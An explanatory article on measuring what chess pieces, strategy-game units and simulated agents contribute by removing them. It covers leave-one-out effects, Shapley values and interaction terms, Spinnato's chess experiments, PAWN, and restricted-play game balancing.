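# Measuring what each unit or agent contributes by removing it, in strategy games and multi-agent simulations

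## How removing a component can explain an outcome

In an ablation study, an analyst removes or disables one component of a system, runs the system again, and compares the result with that of the intact system. Machine-learning researchers routinely do this by blanking out patches of an input image, retraining a model without some of its training examples, or switching off neurons inside it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these practices share techniques and differ mainly in what they remove. Strategy games and multi-agent simulations, in which many programs or simulated people act in one environment, seem well suited to the same method because they are already divided into units and agents.

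In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (October 2025), Francesco Spinnato of the University of Pisa removes pieces from a chess position and records how an engine's estimate of White's winning chances changes. The closing discussion suggests applying the same approach to turn-based strategy games, where one could remove units or resources to measure their effect on the probability of victory. It also suggests that removing an agent from a multi-agent simulation, or altering its behaviour, could show how cooperation, competition or coordination produces "emergent outcomes", roughly meaning outcomes that can't be obtained by adding up what the agents do separately. Spinnato gives each suggestion one sentence and tested neither. The discussion names no particular strategy game or simulation and gives no procedure for removing an agent from one.

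The reasoning behind such a test is much older than machine learning. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two situations are alike except that one factor is absent from the second, and the outcomes differ, then that factor made the difference. The paper examines 26 methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models and shows that all of them work by withholding input features, such as a patient's age or a region of an image. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the measurements. The same framework fits Spinnato's proposal, with units or agents in place of features. One large complication is that the remaining units can react to a loss, whereas input features cannot.

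### Coalitions and the value function

A component here is the piece, unit, resource, agent, single action or rule that the analyst removes or alters. The components left in place during a test form a coalition, a term from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain together. Here the term does not imply any intention to help. The value function v(S) gives the outcome when only the components in the set S are present. The outcome can be a win probability, a total reward or any other measurable number.

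Suppose that a small army in a turn-based game consists of a knight, an archer and a healer, and that many games against the same opponent yield these (invented) win probabilities:

| Units present | Win probability v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Knight | 0.2 |
| Archer | 0.2 |
| Healer | 0 |
| Knight and archer | 0.5 |
| Knight and healer | 0.5 |
| Archer and healer | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.8 |

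The healer never wins alone because it cannot attack. Pairing it with the knight raises the win probability from 0.2 to 0.5. It doesn't improve the archer's chances, perhaps because the archer dies from the first hit, before it can be healed.

### Leave-one-out effects, Shapley values and interaction terms

The leave-one-out effect of a component is the change in outcome when that component is removed and everything else stays: v(all) − v(all except i). Removing the knight lowers the win probability from 0.8 to 0.2, an effect of 0.6. Removing only the archer or only the healer lowers it to 0.5, so each has an effect of 0.3.

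The three effects sum to 1.2, although the army's chance of winning is only 0.8. The sum is too high because the healer's usefulness depends on the knight. Removing either one eliminates the gain they produce together, so that gain is counted twice, once in the knight's 0.6 and once in the healer's effect. Testing each unit by itself instead gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which sum to 0.4 and leave half of the army's chance of winning unexplained.

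Lloyd Shapley's solution, published in 1953, considers the situations in between as well. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Imagine the units arriving on the battlefield one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each unit receives credit for the change in win probability at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all the orders. Three units can arrive in six orders:

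| Order of arrival | Knight | Archer | Healer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, archer, healer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Knight, healer, archer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Archer, knight, healer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Archer, healer, knight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Healer, knight, archer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Healer, archer, knight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The averages sum to 0.8. For n components the general formula is

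φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For the healer the weights are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving after the knight alone, 1/6 for arriving after the archer alone and 1/3 for arriving last. The calculation is therefore 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.15.

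Shapley derived this formula from four axioms, which Serrano (2007) sets out in *Cooperative Games*. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one. In Spinnato's chess positions, the empty coalition is a board with only the two kings, and its value is 0.5. Symmetry requires equal scores for two components that contribute the same amount to every coalition. The dummy-player axiom requires a score of zero for a component that never changes any coalition's value. Additivity applies when the value being measured is a sum, such as gold captured plus territory held, and requires each unit's score to equal its score for gold plus its score for territory. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Serrano regards additivity as a mathematical convenience with the least ethical content of the four, and notes that Peyton Young avoided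 it in 1985. Young replaced additivity and the dummy axiom with the requirement that a player's score depend only on its marginal contributions, and derived the same formula.

Neither the leave-one-out effect nor the Shapley value shows which units depend on which. For that the analyst needs interaction terms, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) defines the dividend of a coalition as the surplus it creates: its value minus the surpluses of all the smaller coalitions inside it. The knight and the archer each have a dividend of 0.2, and the healer has 0. The remaining terms follow step by step:

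- Knight and archer: 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1
- Knight and healer: 0.5 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.3
- Archer and healer: 0.2 − 0.2 − 0 = 0
- All three: 0.8 − (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0) = 0

The last zero means that the trio achieves nothing beyond what its members and pairs already account for.

These terms explain why the healer has three different scores. Alone it scores 0 because its individual term is 0. Its leave-one-out effect is 0.3 because removing a component also removes every interaction it takes part in, and the healer's only interaction, with the knight, is worth 0.3. Its Shapley value is 0.15 because the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of the coalition that produced it, as *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) shows in general form. The knight's Shapley value is 0.4, which is the other 0.15 plus its own 0.2 and half of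 the 0.1 it shares with the archer.

They also show a difficulty with Spinnato's suggestion about simulations. The archer and the healer have the same leave-one-out effect, 0.3, but the archer contributes 0.2 by itself and 0.1 through its combination with the knight, while everything the healer contributes depends on the knight. Removing a single agent cannot distinguish these two cases. The analyst has to remove the knight, the healer and then both together, and combine the results with that of the full army: 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3. This is the interaction between the knight and the healer when the archer is present throughout. It is not yet evidence of cooperation, because a healer that mechanically restores the nearest wounded unit could produce it as easily as one that plans around the knight's attacks.

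Redundant components cause the opposite problem, because removing them one at a time can make each look unimportant. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law, with one party holding 35 seats and five others holding 13 each. If any single party leaves, the rest still have a majority, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. The Shapley values are 1/3 for the large party and 2/15 for each small one. The large party gets 1/3 because it turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it joins third or fourth of the six, which happens in a third of all orders. Similarly, if an army has two healers and either could keep the knight alive, removing one would have little effect, but removing both could lose the knight. Covert and colleagues note that correlated input features can likewise all score near zero when removed one at a time, even when they matter a great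 deal as a group.

Whether to use the Shapley value or the leave-one-out effect depends on the purpose. Spinnato warns that a piece's score is an average over many hypothetical boards, not the change that would follow from removing the piece. In the example, the healer's Shapley value is 0.15, but removing the healer lowers the army's win probability by 0.3. This drop is the leave-one-out effect, which a player needs when deciding which unit to protect this turn. The Shapley value is the right measure for a designer who wants to divide the army's whole win probability among its units without counting anything twice.

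### What the analyst has to choose

The table of win probabilities depends on several decisions that it doesn't show. One is the size of a component. If the analyst treats the knight and healer as a single squad, the squad's leave-one-out effect is 0.6 (0.8 with it, 0.2 without), whereas the separate effects of its two members sum to 0.9. Another is whether a component is tied to a particular time. Rege (2026) argues in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that, for systems that learn from data generated by their own behaviour, an explanation should concern a particular event at a particular moment, since the same event can have different effects earlier or later. By the same reasoning, "the healer" and "the healer's action on turn four" are different components, and removing one may reveal little about the effect of the other.

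Removing a component also requires a rule for what replaces it, called the removal protocol. In the methods that Covert and colleagues review, researchers replace a missing feature with zero or a default value, average the prediction over plausible values, or train a separate model that never had the feature. In a game, the replacement can be nothing, an idle agent, random actions, another agent or some safe action, and the same options exist when the component is one language model in a team. For example, deleting the healer frees its square on the map and leaves the enemy with one fewer target. An idle healer still blocks the square and draws attacks that would otherwise hit the knight, and a healer that moves at random may get in the knight's way. Each protocol yields a different v(S), so the healer's score always depends partly on what replaces it.

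For input features, Covert and colleagues argue for averaging over the values that the missing feature tends to take, given the features that remain. They show that no other protocol is consistent with both the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data. Il Idrissi and colleagues give an example in which this protocol credits an input that the model never uses. The model adds two inputs, X1 and X2, and ignores a third, X3, which has correlation ρ with X1. The analyst scores each set of inputs by how much of the variation in the model's output it accounts for. X3 gets a Shapley value of ρ²/4 because it helps to predict X1 when X1 is missing. At a correlation of 0.8, X3 gets 0.16 of the total, and X1's share drops from 0.5 to 0.34. Strategy games have no equivalent of this protocol, because the presence of a knight and an archer implies nothing about what a missing healer would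 have been. The analyst has to choose a stand-in that suits the question and report the choice.

The analyst must next decide whether the remaining units may react. One option is to delete the healer from the record of a finished game and leave every other move unchanged. The knight then still charges on turn five, into a fight it could survive only with healing. The other option is re-simulation, in which the analyst runs the game again without the healer so that the knight, following its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions), can hold back. Rege draws the same distinction for learning systems, between replaying a fixed log and letting the altered learner collect new data, and proves that information from replays cannot in general recover the effect of a true re-run. In one of Rege's examples, a simple learner chooses between uncertain rewards, and the same event appears to help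 under one method and harm under the other. Even in re-simulation, if the knight learned its policy in games that always included a healer, it may go on charging recklessly. A low score without the healer then reflects the knight's training as much as the healer's worth. Retraining the remaining units would remove that confusion, but the analyst would then be comparing two different armies.

The analyst also has to choose which outcome to measure. Win probability, margin of victory and number of surviving units can rank the same army differently, and in a simulation with rivals the total payoff may stay constant while one agent gains at another's expense. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the value function the most consequential choice in the procedure, ahead of the formula that divides the credit. They point out that the axioms behind the Shapley value govern only how to aggregate the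 numbers v(S), and that no method of aggregation can repair a badly chosen v. In Shapley's 1967 paper, v(S) is what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does, and Shapley warns that a single number is not always an adequate description of a game. A win probability is weaker than that guarantee because it holds only against the opponents the analyst used, and it is also an estimate. With 1,000 games per coalition, the difference between win rates of 0.8 and 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is small compared with the healer's effect but could hide the effect of a minor unit in a large army.

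The last consideration is how to weight the coalitions. The leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on the full army minus one unit. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that originated in the study of voting power, gives every coalition the same weight. In the example it matches the Shapley value exactly, because the two can differ only when three or more components interact at once, and here the three-way term is zero. In practice, the number of tests required often determines which measure analysts use. Leave-one-out requires one extra test per component, whereas an exact Shapley value requires testing all 2ⁿ coalitions, which means 8 for three units and more than a million for twenty. Each coalition also needs its own batch of games, so analysts usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders or coalitions.

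Random sampling also works for systems with thousands of parts. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) set random groups of a neural network's internal components to zero, which overrides the components without truly removing them. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which components are still active. When a random tenth of an image classifier's 2,306 components was off, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.75 with the true outputs, compared with 0.52 for predictions built from leave-one-out effects.

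Weighting every order of arrival equally is a convention, and it can let armies that nobody would field affect the scores. In a third of the orders, the healer arrives first, when the battlefield is empty, and gets no credit. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that any other probability distribution over the orders also yields scores that add up to the right total, so an analyst who knows something about how the components come together can choose a distribution that reflects it. Suppose that in this game a player can recruit a healer only after a knight. Averaging over the three of the six orders that remain gives the healer 0.3, the archer about 0.27 and the knight about 0.23. The total is still 0.8, but the ranking of the three units is reversed.

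## Chess pieces: the first worked case

Chess teachers have long asked pupils to work out what a piece is doing by imagining the board without it. Spinnato turned this exercise into a calculation. The components are all the pieces except the kings, and v(S) is the probability that White wins when only the kings and the pieces in S are on the board. The probability comes from a chess engine, a program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the position. Spinnato mainly used Stockfish 17.1, one of the strongest engines available.

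### From an engine's score to a piece's value

Engines give their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers favouring White. These scores have no upper limit, and engines often represent a forced checkmate by an arbitrary huge number that would swamp any average. Spinnato therefore converts the score s into a win probability with a logistic curve:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × s))

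A level position gives 0.5, a lead of one pawn about 0.59, three pawns 0.75 and ten pawns 0.975. The curve comes from the chess website Lichess, which based it on real games.

The program then deletes a subset of the pieces, leaves the side to move and the castling rights unchanged, and gives Stockfish 0.1 seconds to score the resulting position, compared with 5 seconds for the original. It repeats this for other subsets and combines the results with the Shapley formula. Spinnato samples the subsets with SHAP, a tool for explaining predictions with Shapley values, and limits it to 10,000 altered boards per position.

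Spinnato's smallest example has eight subsets, so the calculation is easy to follow. White has rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a queen on c6, and it is White's turn.

| Pieces left besides the kings | White's win probability |
|---|---|
| Both rooks and the queen | 0.500 |
| Rook e4 and the queen | 0.277 |
| Rook e3 and the queen | 0.283 |
| The queen | 0.017 |
| Both rooks | 0.997 |
| Rook e4 | 0.983 |
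| Rook e3 | 0.980 |
| None | 0.500 |

The last row is 0.5 because two bare kings always draw. The queen's Shapley value is 1/3 × (0.017 − 0.5) + 1/6 × (0.277 − 0.983) + 1/6 × (0.283 − 0.980) + 1/3 × (0.5 − 0.997) = −0.56. It is negative because the queen helps Black. Each rook's value is +0.28, so together the rooks exactly offset the queen. The leave-one-out effects are smaller in magnitude, at about 0.22 for each rook and −0.50 for the queen.

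These numbers depend heavily on using a probability as the outcome. With the queen gone, adding a second rook raises White's chances only from about 0.98 to 0.997, although the same change is worth roughly 500 centipawns. The interaction between the rooks on that board is 0.997 − 0.983 − 0.980 + 0.5 = −0.47. It is large and negative because one rook is already enough to win and a probability cannot rise above 1, not because the rooks get in each other's way.

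### Repairing illegal positions

Deleting pieces often produces an illegal position, typically because one side's king is in check while the other side is to move. Spinnato's program first tries switching the side to move. If the engine still rejects the position, the program records a draw (0.5). Spinnato does not report how often either step was necessary.

One of the most striking examples depends on the switch. White's chances are only 0.031, and White's own pawn on f4 blocks the rook on f3 from attacking the black king on f7. With a score of −0.16, the pawn is more harmful to White than any of Black's four pawns. Spinnato notes in a blog post about the method that removing the pawn leaves Black in checkmate. But it is White's turn, so the position is illegal until the program gives the move to Black, who has no escape. In effect, the switch treats the pawn's removal as White's move.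 If the program had recorded 0.5 instead, the pawn's leave-one-out effect would have been about −0.47 rather than −0.97.

Switching the side to move generally mixes the effect of losing a piece with the effect of losing a turn, which can matter a great deal when each side is threatening to capture something valuable. Scoring the position as a draw can create a different error. This score is used when, for instance, both kings are in check, because the position is then illegal whichever side is to move. Suppose White's chances are 0.98 with a certain knight on the board, and removing the knight leaves such a position. The knight is then credited with 0.48 (0.98 minus 0.50 for the draw), even if White would have won just as easily without it. Both repairs are used mostly when a piece that shielded a king is missing, so the errors will tend to affect blocked attacks and pins, which are among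 the patterns the method is supposed to reveal.

### The example positions

In one endgame, each side has a rook and four pawns, yet White's win probability is 0.975. Pawns hem in Black's rook, which contributes 0.32 to its side, while White's freer rook contributes 0.56. Two other examples compare a bishop with a knight. In an open position that favours White, the white bishop scores 0.36 and the black knight 0.26. In a blocked position that favours Black, the black knight scores 0.40 and the white bishop 0.27.

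In another example, a white bishop pins Black's queen, meaning the queen cannot move away without exposing Black's king. The queen's contribution to Black is only 0.23, less than the rook's 0.27, while the bishop's contribution to White is 0.41. Spinnato suggests that a novice could discover the pin from these numbers. However, White's win probability is already 0.999, so removing the queen could raise it by at most 0.001. The rest of the queen's 0.23 comes from hypothetical boards that lack other pieces, including boards without the bishop, where nothing pins the queen.

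These scores agree with a chess teacher's judgement, but they are weak evidence that the method can identify a well-placed piece. In each of the four positions, the piece that Spinnato describes as better belongs to the winning side. Shapley values must add up to the difference in value between the full board and the bare kings, so the winning side's pieces always have a higher total than the losing side's. Positions in which the losing side has the better-placed piece would be a harder test. The white pawn on f4 is more convincing evidence because its score shows that it hurts its own side, which the required total doesn't force any piece to do.

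The choice of outcome also limits what a low score can mean. In a puzzle where White can force checkmate in two moves, a white knight scores only 0.02, and Spinnato suggests that a solver could ignore it. The score shows that the knight adds little to White's chances of winning eventually, but not that the checkmate in two would work without the knight, which Black's rook captures in the solution.

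Spinnato also compared Stockfish with Leela, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. White's chance of winning is 0.906 according to Stockfish and 0.671 according to Leela. With Stockfish, a white rook on f6 is worth 0.41 and the black queen on h8 is worth 0.30 to Black. With Leela, both are worth 0.35. Part of the gap may come from converting centipawns to winning chances, since Lichess designed its curve for Stockfish's centipawns and Leela's may not be equivalent. The piece values are also estimates, because the position has 16 pieces besides the kings, which form 65,536 subsets, and the program could test at most 10,000 of them. Spinnato gives no margin of error for these values.

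Spinnato selected all of these positions as illustrations, and left testing whether the explanations help people learn chess to future work.

### Tests with players and replayed games

An earlier paper, *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), tested a related method called SARFA, which aims to explain why an engine chose a particular move. SARFA removes one piece at a time and compares the chosen move with the alternatives. A piece scores highly if removing it makes the chosen move less attractive relative to the others without changing how the others compare with each other. A queen that plays no part in a tactic therefore scores low, even though losing it would ruin the position.

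Forty club-level players tried 15 puzzles. They solved 57% without help and 72% when SARFA highlighted the important pieces, and their average time fell from 78 to 67 seconds. With highlighting from an older method, which marked many irrelevant pieces, they solved 41%. A plausible-looking explanation can therefore make players do worse than they would with no explanation, which is a reason not to assume that Spinnato's scores would help learners.

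Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, checked piece scores against later play in Breakthrough, a game in which each side tries to get a piece to the far end of the board. Pálsson removed the piece that a method ranked highest or lowest, and a trained program then played out the game against itself. With nothing removed, the player to move won 51% of games from positions that the program had judged even.

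| Method used to rank the pieces | Wins after removing the top piece | Wins after removing the bottom piece |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (hiding one piece at a time) | 31% | 46% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 38% | 58% |

Occlusion, a leave-one-out method, was better at finding the piece whose loss would hurt the player most, while Shapley values were better at finding a piece the player could spare. Win rates even rose after that spare piece was removed. Pálsson suggests this may be because having fewer pieces helped the player avoid being forced into a harmful move.

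### PAWN and the effect of a single removal

*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, April 2026) defines a piece's value as the change in the engine's score when that piece alone is removed (its leave-one-out effect). The paper attributes this definition to Spinnato, although Spinnato averages over many subsets of pieces. Stockfish already included the simpler leave-one-out measure. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) records a change by Tomasz Sobczyk that displays estimated piece values by "remove-piece, evaluate, put-piece".

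Tang and colleagues applied this definition using Stockfish 17, keeping the scores in centipawns. One dataset contains 12.3 million piece values from 533,540 positions in 7,656 slow games that grandmasters played in 2023. Another contains 11.7 million values from games played by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. They then trained a neural network to predict a piece's value without calling the engine. One part of the network compresses the whole board into 512 numbers, and another combines these with the piece's type, colour and square.

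On positions from games held out of training, the network's average error was 65 centipawns for the grandmaster data and 73 for the Carlsen data. Networks given only the piece and its square did worse, with errors of at least 78 and 83. This suggests that much of a piece's value depends on the rest of the board. For example, the full network values one black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns, because pawns block its diagonal, and another on g7 at 950, because it is attacking along an open diagonal. Without the rest of the board, a network values both at 539. An error of 65 centipawns is small compared with the value of a typical knight in this dataset (about 505), but it is over 40% of the value of a typical pawn (about 154). The compressed board also omits whose turn it is, which Tang and colleagues think may add to the error.

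With a pawn as 1, the measured value of a typical knight is 3.3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 3.8 and a queen 5.1, whereas beginners learn that a rook is worth 5 and a queen 9 or 10. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to newer versions of Stockfish, which tie centipawns to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. A player who is already a knight down is probably losing, so further losses change the score less and less. So the ceiling that made Spinnato's second rook look almost worthless also affects scores in centipawns.

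PAWN skips any piece whose removal would make the position illegal. In a position from the 2023 world championship tiebreak, a black rook on g6 blocks an attack on its king. Removing the rook would leave Black in check on White's turn, which is illegal, so the rook gets no value. About 1% of all values are missing for this reason or because Stockfish behaved inconsistently, and Tang and colleagues did not check whether the gaps bias the results. The gaps probably introduce a small bias, since the pieces skipped because of illegal positions are mostly those that protect a king.

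### Kings, crowded boards and unreachable positions

Neither method can value a king, because the engine cannot score a position without one. Spinnato illustrates this limitation with a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov at the European Individual Championship in Jerusalem, where the best move is a quiet step by the white king, which gets no score. The same problem arises with any component that a system cannot run without, such as the coordinating agent in some teams of language models. An analyst could count removing the king as a lost game, but the resulting score would reflect only the rules and would be the same for a badly placed king as for a well placed one.

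An alternative is to hide the king from the engine while leaving it on the board. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, trained a chess network together with a filter that hides as many pieces from it as possible. In one puzzle, the filter gave low importance to the king that White was about to checkmate. They suspect that the network could infer the king's location from a nearby rook, since the two often stand together, and the king's importance did rise when they moved it to a less usual square. This approach measures how much information the network needs about a piece rather than how much the piece contributes to winning.

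Spinnato's method struggles with crowded boards because it scores every subset of the pieces. Its practical limit is about 14 pieces besides the kings, which takes around five minutes on a laptop. A game starts with 30 such pieces, which form over a billion subsets, and scoring them all at 0.1 seconds each would take more than three years. Spinnato proposes removing pieces in groups or using chess knowledge to choose the samples. PAWN avoids the problem because it needs only one extra evaluation per piece, but it does not measure how pieces work together.

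Many of the boards that Spinnato's program scores are legal but could never arise from the original position. Hammersborg and Strümke consider this kind of method unsuitable for chess, because even a small change to the board usually transforms the position. The objection is weaker for an engine such as Stockfish, which searches each altered board afresh, than for a network that only recognises patterns from its training. But even if every score is accurate, the average describes a piece's worth across boards the player will never face. Removing pieces also reveals little about empty squares, as Puri and colleagues point out, although an open column can matter as much as the rook that uses it.

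### Why chess is an easy case

Despite these problems, chess spares the analyst most of the choices that arise in other games and simulations. Stockfish alone can score almost any board in a fraction of a second. It searches for good moves by both sides after each removal, so its score already accounts for how the players would react. The analyst therefore does not need to run a batch of games for each coalition.

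All the pieces on one side also belong to a single player, so they have no separate payoffs that could conflict. Whatever helps White hurts Black equally, and one number can therefore describe the outcome for both players.

Finally, the pieces have no policies, so a bishop has no learned behavior that could depend on a partner or change when that partner is removed. An empty square is also the obvious replacement for a missing piece. Without policies, chess cannot show how an analyst would detect cooperation. The interaction of −0.47 between the two rooks comes from the rules and the shape of the probability curve, since the rooks make no choices.

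## Units and cards in strategy games: removing them or forbidding their use

Removing a unit from a strategy game is more complicated than removing a piece from a chessboard, because in most strategy games players choose and spend resources on their units, cards or technologies, plan around them and prepare for their opponent's. Removing one can therefore change what both sides do long before anyone would have used it. Game designers met this problem when they tried to measure whether a card or weapon was too strong, as part of the fine-tuning they call balancing. One solution is to leave the element in the game and forbid one player to use it.

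### Restricted play

Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2012) named this method in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play* and built a tool for it. In *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, Jaffe (2013) explains why counting how often players use an element is a poor substitute. Chess players move their knights far more often than their kings, but the freedom to move the king is essential to the game. Frequencies can also be accidental, because a computer player may happen to favour one of several equally good strategies.

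The formal measure compares an agent A with A_R, the same agent under a restriction R such as "never play this card". The probability that A_R beats A, with a tie counting as half a win, measures the card's importance. If both sides start with the same cards, two unrestricted copies of A would each score 0.5, so the card's value is 0.5 minus the score of A_R. This is a leave-one-out effect in which the card is removed by banning its use, and A knows about the ban and exploits it. The same formula covers many other restrictions, such as using a card at most k times, playing it at the first opportunity, looking only one move ahead, or choosing at random.

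The test case was *Monsters Divided*, a card game for teaching fractions to schoolchildren. In the version under study, each player has three monster cards: a red 1/1, a green 1/2 and a blue 1/6. Both players reveal a monster at the same time, and the two colours determine the rule for the round. Blue overrides red, red overrides green, and green overrides blue. The highest fraction wins a red round, the lowest wins a blue round, and the one closest to 1/2 wins a green round. Players may also use a power card, which adds to or multiplies either player's fraction. The winner of a round takes a trophy in the colour of the winning monster. A player wins the game by collecting one trophy of each colour or three of the same colour.

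The designers had to choose the power cards. For each candidate, the tool computed optimal play for both sides and reported how often a restricted player would win:

| Power card under test | Never plays green | Never plays blue | Never plays red |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1/2 | 13.5% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| +2/3 | 12.4% | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| +2 | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% |

With the +1/2 card, banning green hurts the player least, and Jaffe concluded that green was too weak because it could not beat red even with the card. With +2/3, blue was too strong. The +2 card made the three monsters almost exactly equal. Each ban lowers the player's chance of winning by 36 to 43 percentage points, so for every power card the three losses add up to well over 100 points, although a player has only 50 to lose. As with the knight and the healer, the losses overlap, so they cannot serve as shares of the player's chance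 of winning.

A player who could never multiply their own fraction by 2/3 still won 47.4% of games when that was the only power card, so the option was almost worthless. The opposite restriction forces a player to use a card as soon as possible. In a later version, a player who had to multiply their own fraction by 4 at the first opportunity won only 3.8% of games, and the designers did not want a card that punished beginners so heavily. After about twenty versions they settled on ×2/3 and +1/2, and Jaffe estimates that the tool saved up to twenty rounds of manual evaluation. The study stops when the cards were ready for playtesting, so it does not show how well the percentages predict what happens when schoolchildren play.

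That gap matters because the calculation assumes perfect players. An optimal opponent exploits a ban on green from the first round, whereas a ten-year-old may never notice it. The restricted player also compensates perfectly, so the calculation could overstate or understate the ban's effect on real players. Exact solutions are also feasible only for small games. In a game without chance or simultaneous moves, such as chess, perfect play always leads to the same result. Removing a piece would then change the result of every game or of none, so a win rate would have no meaning.

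Jaffe proposed replacing the perfect players with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The analyst can ban a card by deleting it from the list of legal moves, and can adjust the program's strength by changing the number of continuations it tries. The opponent can exploit the ban by applying it when simulating the restricted player's moves. Some bans remain hard to compute. For example, to find out whether a beginner could do well with only a handful of moves, the program would have to search every possible handful.

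### Four meanings of "remove the archer"

Removing a unit can mean several things, and restricted play is one of them. The full army of a knight, an archer and a healer won 80% of its games. The table gives four tests that could each be called removing the archer. The 0.5 comes from the earlier example, and the other figures are invented to show how much the results can vary.

| Test | Win probability with the archer | Win probability in the test | Apparent worth |
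|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the archer from the position on turn six | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Start the game without it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Start without it and hire a second knight for the same price | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Forbid it to shoot, without telling the opponent | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Deleting an archer in the middle of a game measures only what it can still do. The archer gets no credit for the enemies it has already killed, which may have been most of its work. Deletion can also overstate the archer's value, because a knight may be standing somewhere that is safe only under the archer's cover. The players can re-plan their remaining moves, but they cannot take back the earlier ones.

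If the army starts without the archer, both sides can plan for its absence from the first turn. The knight can stay closer to the healer, and the opponent can go without shields. This test suits a player who wants to know how much weaker an army would be if it lost its archer before a battle.

A designer setting the archer's price needs to know what else the same money would buy. In this example the archer adds 0.3 to the army but only 0.1 more than a second knight would. The difference is especially important in games with an economy, such as Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on *Civilization*. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how technology, diplomacy, expansion, the army and other areas of Freeciv all compete for one pool of city production. Deleting an army without returning the production spent on it would make military spending look better than it is.

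The last test separates the value of the archer's threat from the value of its shooting. An opponent who doesn't know about the ban will still avoid open ground, so the archer protects the army without shooting. That protection disappears once the opponent finds out. Restricted play always assumes that the opponent knows, so its results include the value of the threat.

### Who gets to re-plan

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show exactly how much the effect of a ban depends on how the players react. Suppose one player may no longer play rock. Before the ban, both players chose each option a third of the time, which is the optimal strategy, and each scored 0.5, counting ties as half. Assume that a restricted player who does not re-plan splits their choices equally between paper and scissors.

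| Who re-plans after the ban | Restricted player's score | Apparent worth of rock |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only the restricted player | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only the opponent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Rock appears worthless against an opponent who keeps choosing at random, because every strategy scores 0.5. An opponent who knows about the ban can play scissors every time, which beats paper and ties with scissors, and the restricted player's score falls to 0.25. The restricted player can limit the loss by playing scissors two thirds of the time and paper one third. The opponent's best reply is then to mix scissors with some rock, and the score settles at 1/3.

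The same logic holds in larger games. Suppose the opponent's policy stays fixed and an army's policy was designed for a team with an archer. Without the archer, the best available policy wins at least as often as the old one, since the player could always keep the old one. Testing with the old policy therefore gives a drop in win rate at least as large as the true one, and usually larger. For example, the knight keeps charging after its healer has gone. Letting the opponent re-plan, unlike letting the player re-plan, makes the drop larger, because the opponent can look for ways to exploit the archer's absence.

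An analyst should therefore report which side could adapt, and how. Jaffe's tool solves each restricted game from scratch, so both sides adapt fully.

### Automated balancing since 2012

Most recent balancing systems measure whether a game is fair to both sides, but not what each element contributes. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trains a program to adjust the map and rewards it based only on how often each player wins. *Level the Level* (2025) applies the idea to players with different abilities. It also describes earlier work by Beau and colleagues that used simulated games to estimate the effects of individual actions.

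*Turn-Based Combat Arena* (Vasyuta, Malitskyi and colleagues, 2026) scores unit types in simulated battles between teams of eight on a 20-by-20 board. The five types are light infantry, heavy infantry, cavalry, short-range archers and long-range artillery. The researchers adjusted each type's attack and defence levels to make the types equally useful, and compared several definitions of "equally useful".

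One definition matches teams of a single type against each other and equalises their kills. Another uses mixed teams, with one unit of each type plus three more of the type being tested. The simplest, victory impact, draws both teams at random and records how many units of each type the winning team had at the start. Each team has eight units and there are five types, so each type should average 1.6 units on the winning team if all types are equally useful.

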